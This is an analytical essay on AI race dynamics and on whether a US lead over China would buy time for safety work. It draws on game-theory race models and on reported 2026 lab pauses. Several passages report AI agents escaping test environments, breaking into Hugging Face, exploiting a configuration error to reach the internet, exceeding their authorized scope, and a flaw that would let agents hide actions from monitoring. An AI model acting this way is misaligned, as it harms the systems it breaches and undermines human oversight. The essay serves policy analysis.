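Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability, more testing, and better operations inside the labs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Interpretability means studying what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. These tasks differ greatly in how long they take, and the record is better for some than for others.

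**Testing before release.** Tests of what a model can do are fairly quick. The British and American institutes published preliminary results on Kimi K3's cyber skills a week after Moonshot announced the model, and CAISI's broader evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro began in April and was public in May. American companies already hold back their best models for longer than these tests take. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the US lead to account for this delay, though that is one writer's estimate, and companies may have other reasons to wait. A company with a two-month lead could therefore run a standard set of tests if it accepted some risk of losing first place. It is harder to test whether a model would misbehave when it believed nobody was watching, and a clean result after a few weeks is only weak evidence that it wouldn't.

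**Fixing a failure.** Repairs are less predictable because nobody knows in advance how many attempts they will need. In a procedure described by Anthropic's alignment researchers, developers audit a model during training, look for the approximate cause of any sign of misalignment, rewind the last stages of training to a point before the problem, and try again. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned or has failed so consistently that they need a different plan. According to Parrack, OpenAI lost "weeks to months" in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. One such repair might fit into two months. Three in a row, at a month or more each, would use up the whole time budget of a company with a six-month lead.

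**Protecting the weights.** Parrack cites a 2024 study by RAND, a policy research institute, for the claim that frontier labs are not on course to secure their model weights against a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. The work involves buildings, hardware, staff and government agencies, and a company seems unlikely to finish it in two or three months. The rest of the lead isn't dependable until the weights are secure, so a country with a short lead needs this protection most, even though it has the least time to put it in place.

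**Research on how models work.** Interpretability and alignment research has no completion date. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead could cover. Both are expert judgments about unsolved problems, and both could be right, because an extra year or two could reduce the risk a lot and still leave a large one.

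Anthropic wants democracies to use the time a lead gives them to set rules, but legislation may be the slowest task of all. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take "several years" to act. If Congress started only when a dangerous model appeared, even a 24-month lead might run out before the law took effect. The extra time is more useful for legislation that is already well advanced.

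Some safety work therefore does take longer than two months, mainly security, research and lawmaking. Routine testing can fit into a short lead. An 18-month lead would make the most difference, compared with today's, to work that needs three to 12 months. The most likely examples are repeated repairs and focused research projects.

### Plans for different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ranks four safety strategies by how much political will they require and matches them to the time available in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly under control. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time and devotes it to a concentrated safety effort. In Plan C, the leading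 company has no such backing and uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. It then hands the work over to AI systems, quickly and perhaps in a "janky" way. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would fall within Plan B, and the present US lead over China is about as long as the lead in Plan C. But Greenblatt's two to nine months are one company's lead over all its rivals, and the leading American company usually has a smaller lead over its American competitors than over Chinese ones. A national lead of six months gives that company six months only if the other American companies also slow down, for instance because a law requires it. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said the race among American companies differs from the race with China in that a single law can bind all the American companies,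 while no law can bind both countries.

The time spans in these plans are estimates, based on judgments about politics and competition, of how much time each degree of political support might yield. They don't establish whether that time would be enough. Plan C includes a rushed handover because Greenblatt doesn't expect people to finish the work themselves in two to nine months.

Redwood Research has also published *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which advises an imaginary AI developer called Magma. It treats a coordinated pause of more than about four months as long, and a six-month lead would not allow a pause of that length in the table. It also includes an outcome in which Magma willingly lets others overtake it, which conflicts with the claim that the leader has to stay in front. If the leader's own model is the greatest danger, giving up the lead could be safer, even though a rival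 would then face the same problem.

### Whether AI could do the work faster

If AI systems did most of the safety research, a year's work might fit into a few months. A company that stopped developing stronger models could also use the freed computing power for safety research, running many more AI researchers and experiments at once.

Parrack gives a figure for how much this might help. Research doesn't divide neatly into parallel pieces, so he estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as another does research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root relationship:

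speed-up ≈ √(increase in compute)

To finish 12 months of work in three months, a lab would need about 16 times as much compute. If safety research went from a tenth of a lab's research compute to all of it, it would go about 3.2 times as fast, and 12 months of work would take a little under four months. That is only slightly more than the usable delay from a six-month lead.

The estimate is for AI research in general, and safety research may be harder to speed up. AIs do research best when they can check their results automatically, for example by running a program or measuring a score. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a powerful model is trustworthy. The AIs doing the research would also be the same kind of model as the ones they study, so they could miss flaws they share. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous" and doubts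 that, even with such plans, a reliable method for aligning superintelligent AI is only a year or two away.

Tools that automate safety research would also speed up the development of stronger models, including in China. If safety research went three times as fast but Chinese labs also advanced three times as fast, the lead would last a third as long and the same amount of safety work would get done. Automation allows more safety work during the lead only if it speeds up the leader's safety work more than the follower's progress. The leader has some advantage here because it has better models and more chips.

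### Objections to the argument

Even if American companies used a long lead perfectly, Chinese developers would eventually build equally dangerous models, perhaps without the same precautions. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

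The usual reply is that the world would be better prepared by the time the follower caught up. Safety methods can spread, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that well-built AI is likely to be one of the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. This reply works for dangers that defenders can prepare for and for safety methods that are easy to adopt. If safe models were much more expensive or less capable, a follower in a hurry would have a reason to ignore the methods, and the lead would only have delayed the problem.

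Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. That is plausible in theory, but a government whose companies are losing because of American trade rules may be less willing to cooperate with Washington. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if that failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

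**Extra time is useful only when models are close to being dangerous.** Amodei shares this concern, and thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He has seen a version of the problem at Anthropic. He writes in his June essay that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, minor requirements can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing.

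On this view a leader should save its lead until models are close to dangerous, and Amodei believes that time has come. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. But nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level lies, so a leader could easily use its lead too early or too late. Saving the lead is also risky because if AI research speeds up in both countries just as models become dangerous, the same gap in capability will give the leader fewer months.

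Preparations that take a long time, such as protecting model weights and passing laws, also need to start early. Neither requires a nearly dangerous model to study, so a country can begin both without giving up any of its lead. That leaves more of the later delay for research that needs the newest models.

**If safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, delaying those models also delays the research.** A company could avoid this by building a new model and letting its researchers study it for months before customers and Chinese labs get access. According to ChinaTalk, this kind of delay might leave the true gap unchanged.

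Delaying a model's release offers less protection than it seems to, because the model can do harm before then. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while no customer was using them. A delay prevents misuse by outsiders but doesn't stop a company from running thousands of copies internally or using them to build a more capable successor. In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposes speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, along with evaluators who work inside the companies. Such limits would slow development itself, so they would use up the lead, which a delayed release might not do.

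## What formal models of technology races predict

How much of its lead the leader can safely spend depends partly on the follower, which may cut corners to catch up or hold back because it also fears a disaster. In the informal argument, the leader can spend that time as it likes, but game theorists have built models that work out both sides' choices together. None of these models measures a lead in months, but they help identify when a longer lead would reduce risk.

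### The basic race

Several later models extend the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out for a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins the race. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

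Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is higher by Δ, and both know this. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without provoking the follower:

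leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the follower's safety level in the same situation as 1 − e times the leader's. These levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.125 and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. If the gap is 0.6, the leader's safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. At a gap of 0.8 or more, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

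These probabilities are unrealistically high because the model assumes that a winner without precautions always causes a disaster. The way they change with the gap is more informative. Total safety costs one point of score, so Δ is the lead as a fraction of the cost of total safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't convert this into months, but it is easy to do with one more assumption. If full precautions would delay a project by T months, a lead of L months is a gap of L/T. With enmity still at 0.8, the chance of disaster is:

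| Lead in months | Full precautions take 12 months | Full precautions take 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 93% |
| 6 | 38% | 79% |
| 18 | 0% | 38% |

The leader can take full precautions once its lead reaches e × T months, where T is the number of months the precautions take. That is just under 10 months if the precautions take a year and almost 29 months if they take three. The present US lead of six to seven months is too short in both cases. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

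Enmity, the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, matters as much as the lead in this formula. Only the follower's enmity counts, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A follower that considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, and a lead of 1.2 months over it would be enough for a full year of precautions. A two-month lead could therefore be enough if the Chinese government were sufficiently afraid of a disaster.

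If the follower ignored the danger completely, the leader could spend no more time on safety than the length of its lead, which is the limit the informal argument assumes. If enmity is 0.8 and full precautions take a year, a leader six months ahead can spend seven and a half months on safety, because the follower also spends a month and a half.

### What changes when teams don't know their positions

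When two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e), where μ is the highest capability a team could have. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + e). In both cases, the safety level is again capped at 1, and the size of the capability gap no longer affects either team's choice. A team that knows its own capability chooses more safety the stronger it is, up to the cap, however close its rival is, so a weak team takes risks even when it is ahead.

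Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the race is safest when nobody knows anything. Whether it also helps to hide the rival's position depends on the circumstances, as their formulas show for two teams:

| Chance of disaster | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability is known | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities are known | 42% | 67% |

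Teams that know each other's capabilities both cut corners when they are close, which makes the race dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger arises if both are weak, because each takes risks without knowing that its rival is weak too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, the higher score only makes victory more likely:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × score advantage))

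The parameter m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because an advantage gained by cutting corners is then more likely to win the race. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher.

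When both sides know the gap between them, the winner's safety is lowest if they are level and rises as the gap widens, in both the formula and the simulations. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing the gap. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

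The size of the US lead over China in AI is somewhere between public and private knowledge, because published test results give both governments only a rough idea of it. If small advantages are decisive, a credible report that the lead had shrunk to a month could itself make both sides less careful.

### When a follower is more dangerous than an equal

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) reaches a different result about distance. It models a race over many rounds. Each side has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each round. It can wait or use a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if the side using it barely understands it. At the top level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

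In one formal model, the follower is either one level behind the leader or has caught up. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, a follower that is behind waits. Catching up then raises the overall risk. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to win with, a follower that is behind takes the risk of using a version it doesn't fully understand. Catching up then lowers the overall risk, because the follower can get the same power from a version it understands better. The leader may also take more risks against a follower that uses technology it doesn't fully understand, hoping to win before the follower causes a disaster.

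More exactly, the result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology ends the race, in victory or disaster. Under certain conditions on the other quantities, the gap is riskier than a tie when this product is above a threshold and safer when it is below. If the product is lower still, neither side takes any risk. The race is often safest when the follower is so far behind that it has little chance of winning.

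In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues get a different result because a follower in their model can win by luck, and because evenly matched rivals have a reason to wait, since either might soon reach the safe version. If they are right, lengthening the US lead from one month to six could increase the danger, even if lengthening it to two years would reduce it. Their three levels of knowledge don't correspond to months, so we can't tell from their model what length of lead is most dangerous.

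Safety research can also backfire in these models. In one example with low enmity, if each use of the most powerful versions of the technology carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both sides leave them unused, at least until the follower catches up. If research brings that risk just below 17%, both use them at once and the overall risk rises. Larger cuts in the risk per use do lower the overall risk. A leader that lets its safety methods spread may therefore not make the world safer, because a method that only partly works could lead a cautious follower to go ahead.

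*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and also finds that the follower may take the greater risk. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they consider a catastrophe very bad. When the gap is wider, in some cases the leader pauses but the follower races for a chance to overtake. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

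### Races without a finish line

In all these models the race ends when somebody wins, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two firms earn profits continuously until a disaster occurs. Each firm can speed up, slow down or stop development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, and the top speed of development is 1. Disaster is possible only while the best model is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

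The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they summarize in one number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or a safe pace can be stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and permanent racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Consider a leader with a small lead and a hazard of 0.9. If the follower will keep racing after it draws level, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the follower will also slow down after drawing level, the leader deliberately lets it catch up, which the argument for staying in front rules out, and both then continue at a safe pace. To do so, the leader needs good reason to believe that the follower will be careful later.

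In a continuing race, being able to see a rival's behavior helps both sides hold back, because each can respond when the other speeds up. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close leads to corner-cutting, and nobody can react afterward. If firms in a continuing race can hide new models for a while before releasing them, a safe pace becomes harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices.

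*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches a similar conclusion for firms that cannot restart once they stop. When a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. But faster detection is not always better, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

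### How well the models fit the United States and China

The most robust conclusion is that enmity makes a race more dangerous. This holds in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, whatever the two sides know about each other. There is also support for the conclusion that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but mainly when the rival knows that it is behind and has little chance of winning by luck. Even then, the total risk may not fall, because the follower may become more reckless. Some newer work cannot settle whether a longer lead reduces the total risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes that the two players are symmetric.

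The models of races between states treat each country as a single actor. With more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formula uses the leader's distance from the runner-up. The runner-up is usually another American company, so the lead over China counts in the formula only if the American companies act together as one team.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a Chinese lab would probably still build a similar system after losing the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk. The risk then rises, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care.

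The model also treats the prize as fixed, but a longer American lead could make defeat look worse to China. Suppose the lead grows from six months to 18 and China's enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 as a result. If full precautions take three years, the leader's safety rises from 0.42 to 0.63, so tripling the lead raises safety by only 50%.

Leaks from leader to follower are missing from the basic model, but they are simple to add. Suppose that the follower gains λ months for every month the leader spends on precautions. The longest delay that does not make overtaking worthwhile is then

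delay = lead / (e + λ)

With a six-month lead and an enmity of 0.8, the delay falls from 7.5 months to 5.7 if leaks give the follower one month for every four that the leader delays. An 18-month lead would still cover a full year of precautions, but a two-month lead would allow less than two months. Modest leaks therefore weaken the case for a long lead but do not overturn it. Stafford and colleagues also warn that openness can make a follower with no real chance capable enough to gamble.

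Complete sharing, by contrast, would slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the final stage of AI development. In an illustrative calibration, they finish in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interest. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to that same pace because none could get ahead. Real sharing is late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, so the reward for being first remains.

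A leader could also share technology selectively. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and receives other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement. When the rewards for being first are high, though, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is within a certain range.

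## Whether a lead would be spent on safety

Several competing companies decide how fast American AI advances, although game theorists usually treat the United States as a single player. The US government has mostly opposed slowing down. A longer lead over China would give the companies more time, which they could use for safety work or simply to get further ahead.

### Rivalry inside the United States

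First place among American AI companies changes hands within months, and sometimes within weeks. On Epoch's index, OpenAI set a record with GPT-5 in August 2025, Google beat it with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later. The two models tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's general index with 53 points. OpenAI held its share of first place for 19 days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and it scored 58.

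Consider a company that is six months ahead of the best Chinese lab and one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it stops development for three months, it will still be three months ahead of China, but two months behind the American rival. The longest it can stop without losing first place is

delay = the smaller of (lead over China, lead over the nearest American rival)

If the US lead over China grew from six months to 18, this company could still pause for only one month. Export controls hold back Chinese labs, but they don't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

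The argument about China does not apply when an American company loses first place to another American company. If the rival is equally careful, the public loses little, but the company itself could lose customers, investors and staff. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic is seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in what would be the largest stock market listing in history. Even two months in second place could be expensive for a company preparing such a listing.

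Anthropic also says it competes at the frontier to show that a responsible company can succeed, so that others copy its practices. But a company can set that example from second place, as Amodei admits, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. So the pressure to stay ahead of other American companies is mainly commercial.

A law or an agreement that slowed all the American companies together would remove most of that pressure. Amodei's September plan depends on such a law or agreement. The only step Anthropic committed to alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with desks, access badges and the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae points out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. A joint slowdown would also need an exemption from antitrust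 law, because competitors can break that law by agreeing to limit their progress.

### What companies paused in 2026

American companies stopped some of their work in 2026, although the lead over China was only about half a year and their leads over each other were much shorter. The first stops came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

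In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, which they could use to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

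OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, as it announced on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Amodei has written that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious, and that broken training environments it had failed to filter out were part of the cause.

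OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about an eighth of a lead of six and a half months. Amodei once suggested using a quarter of a lead for safety work, which would be about twice as long. OpenAI lost at most 25 days, because the August pause covered only part of its training. Even a two-month lead over China would have been long enough for pauses of this length.

The cases show that companies will pause for a few weeks when they lead China by about half a year, but not that the lead was the reason they paused. Both known pauses at OpenAI followed a failure and ended once the company was satisfied with its repairs, and neither was long enough for an alignment research project. It is also hard to tell how far OpenAI acted out of caution, because its agents had already caused trouble outside the company. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized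 activity by its agents.

A close domestic race did not prevent these pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident at OpenAI, and OpenAI still waited another nine days before resuming training. But stopping for six months is a much bigger sacrifice than stopping for 11 days, and no frontier company has done it yet.

Outside checks also suggest that the pauses left work undone. The evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

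Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

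This is the best evidence that a lead matters to a company's decisions, because Anthropic made pausing depend on one. But the competitor could just as well be American. With OpenAI level with it in early September, Anthropic could have argued that it had no significant lead even if every Chinese lab had been two years behind. The clause also removes a reason to pause when the race is close, and it doesn't guarantee that Anthropic would pause otherwise.

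In August, Anthropic paused some training without a clear lead over OpenAI, which is more than the clause seems to require. Amodei says in his November essay that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says it doesn't always. He adds that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence pushes other companies to race too.

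### Whether any lead would feel long enough

American companies have already had a lead within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 on Epoch's index came out 14 months after GPT-4. Some experts put the lead at three years or more when the first chip controls began in October 2022, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Companies may have taken extra care over particular releases in those years, but the industry did not slow down. The American frontier began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, while GPT-4 was still ahead of every Chinese model.

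Amodei's view that slowing down made little sense in 2023 is a fair defense of that record, but there is still no example to support the claim that companies would behave differently next time.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, doubts that any lead would be enough. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Policymakers ask how far ahead the United States is, but they base their decisions on how far ahead they feel it should be, and the lead they want grows whenever China seems strong at something. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

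Qian supports this by examining claims about China's strengths that people use to argue against slowing down. Some concern what goes into AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others concern how widely people use it. She argues that many of these claims are misleading and that the advantages would matter little during a slowdown:

- **Talent.** Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese salaries are about an eighth of those at American labs.
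- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it. More power does not replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack.
- **Data.** Labs in both countries begin training on much the same internet text, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Later training increasingly drives progress and needs specialized data, for which China's industry is still at an early stage.

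The reaction to new Chinese models in July 2026 fits her account. Chow wrote that within a few days the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, but by autumn the best estimates were again six to seven months.

A person could sincerely want to widen the lead first and slow down later, because a lead of six to seven months is too short for the extra year that Amodei hopes to gain. One way to test that sincerity would be a commitment made in advance. If a company or government said that it would delay development by four months once the lead reached 15 months, outsiders could check whether it did. Anthropic has said how long a lead it wants, but not how long a delay it would accept in return.

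Companies have also cited competition with China to argue against regulation when the US lead was not in doubt. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen later called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. Some of these people no doubt believe what they say, but they can make this argument however long the lead is, because a regulated company can always point to a rival without the same rules.

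The White House has not wanted to slow down either. Before his September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The same month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

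Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is a reason to keep the lead instead of spending it on safety, because if the lead itself protects the country, every month of delay reduces that protection. An official who thinks this way would want a longer lead but would not necessarily slow down after getting one.

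Political opinion can change quickly, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed an administration that had shown little interest in talks with China on AI. Officials changed their minds because of what the model could do, even though the US lead had grown little, if at all. This suggests that a frightening demonstration may do more for safety work than extra months of lead.

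### How much of the lead safety measures would cost

Many safety measures use up almost none of a lead. Scott Alexander's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of the main American proposals, which would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic uses and report dangerous results to the government.

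Alexander based his estimate of the cost of safety tests on two nonprofits that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for similar tests at a large company, or about a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which would probably be $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

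In his essay the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to the cost of training cuts the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage, then

months lost = lead × log(1 + added cost) / log(compute advantage)

| Added training cost | Compute advantage left | Lost from a 12-month lead | Lost from a 24-month lead |
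|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

The last row of the table shows a case Alexander considers, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and lawmakers pass ten measures of that size. The loss would be large, but none of the proposals he discusses comes close to doubling the cost of training.

Converting delay into money is the weakest part of the estimate. A company can make up for a more expensive training run by buying more chips, but more spending wouldn't recover a month spent waiting for test results. If a law required a month of testing before release, the model would be a month older when it came out, whatever the tests cost. That delay would still be much shorter than the present lead, and companies already hold models back for testing.

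Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and better protection would help prevent both theft by Chinese spies and the escape of dangerous models. Chips that reported their location would make smuggling harder. Alexander also expects early, modest rules to reduce the chance of a catastrophe and of the much heavier regulation that might follow it.

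He accuses some opponents of safety rules of caring about the race selectively. His main example is David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who strongly opposed safety regulation while working to loosen export controls. Selling advanced chips to China could shrink the American compute advantage far more than the 1% or 2% the US might lose to safety rules. Sacks, however, questioned whether selling AI chips abroad was bad for the United States at all.

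Alexander's estimate answers the claim that ordinary regulation would lose the race, but it does not cover the slowdown that Amodei wants.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that the current gap between American and Chinese models matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. They want those companies to slow down together even if China will not agree to do the same. ChinaTalk estimates that limits on American companies' compute or on their use of AI for research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese progress depends so much on following American work.

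### Agreement with China instead of a lead

Many people who take the danger seriously still think the United States can't slow down because China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears this reasoning, including from people who admit they are not experts on China. If both countries agreed to slow down, they could gain time without a long lead.

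In *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argue that the United States should compete with China while negotiating with it on shared dangers, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. They say export controls have slowed China's progress but can only delay its development of very powerful AI, because China has plenty of skilled engineers and Washington can't keep it short of computing power forever.

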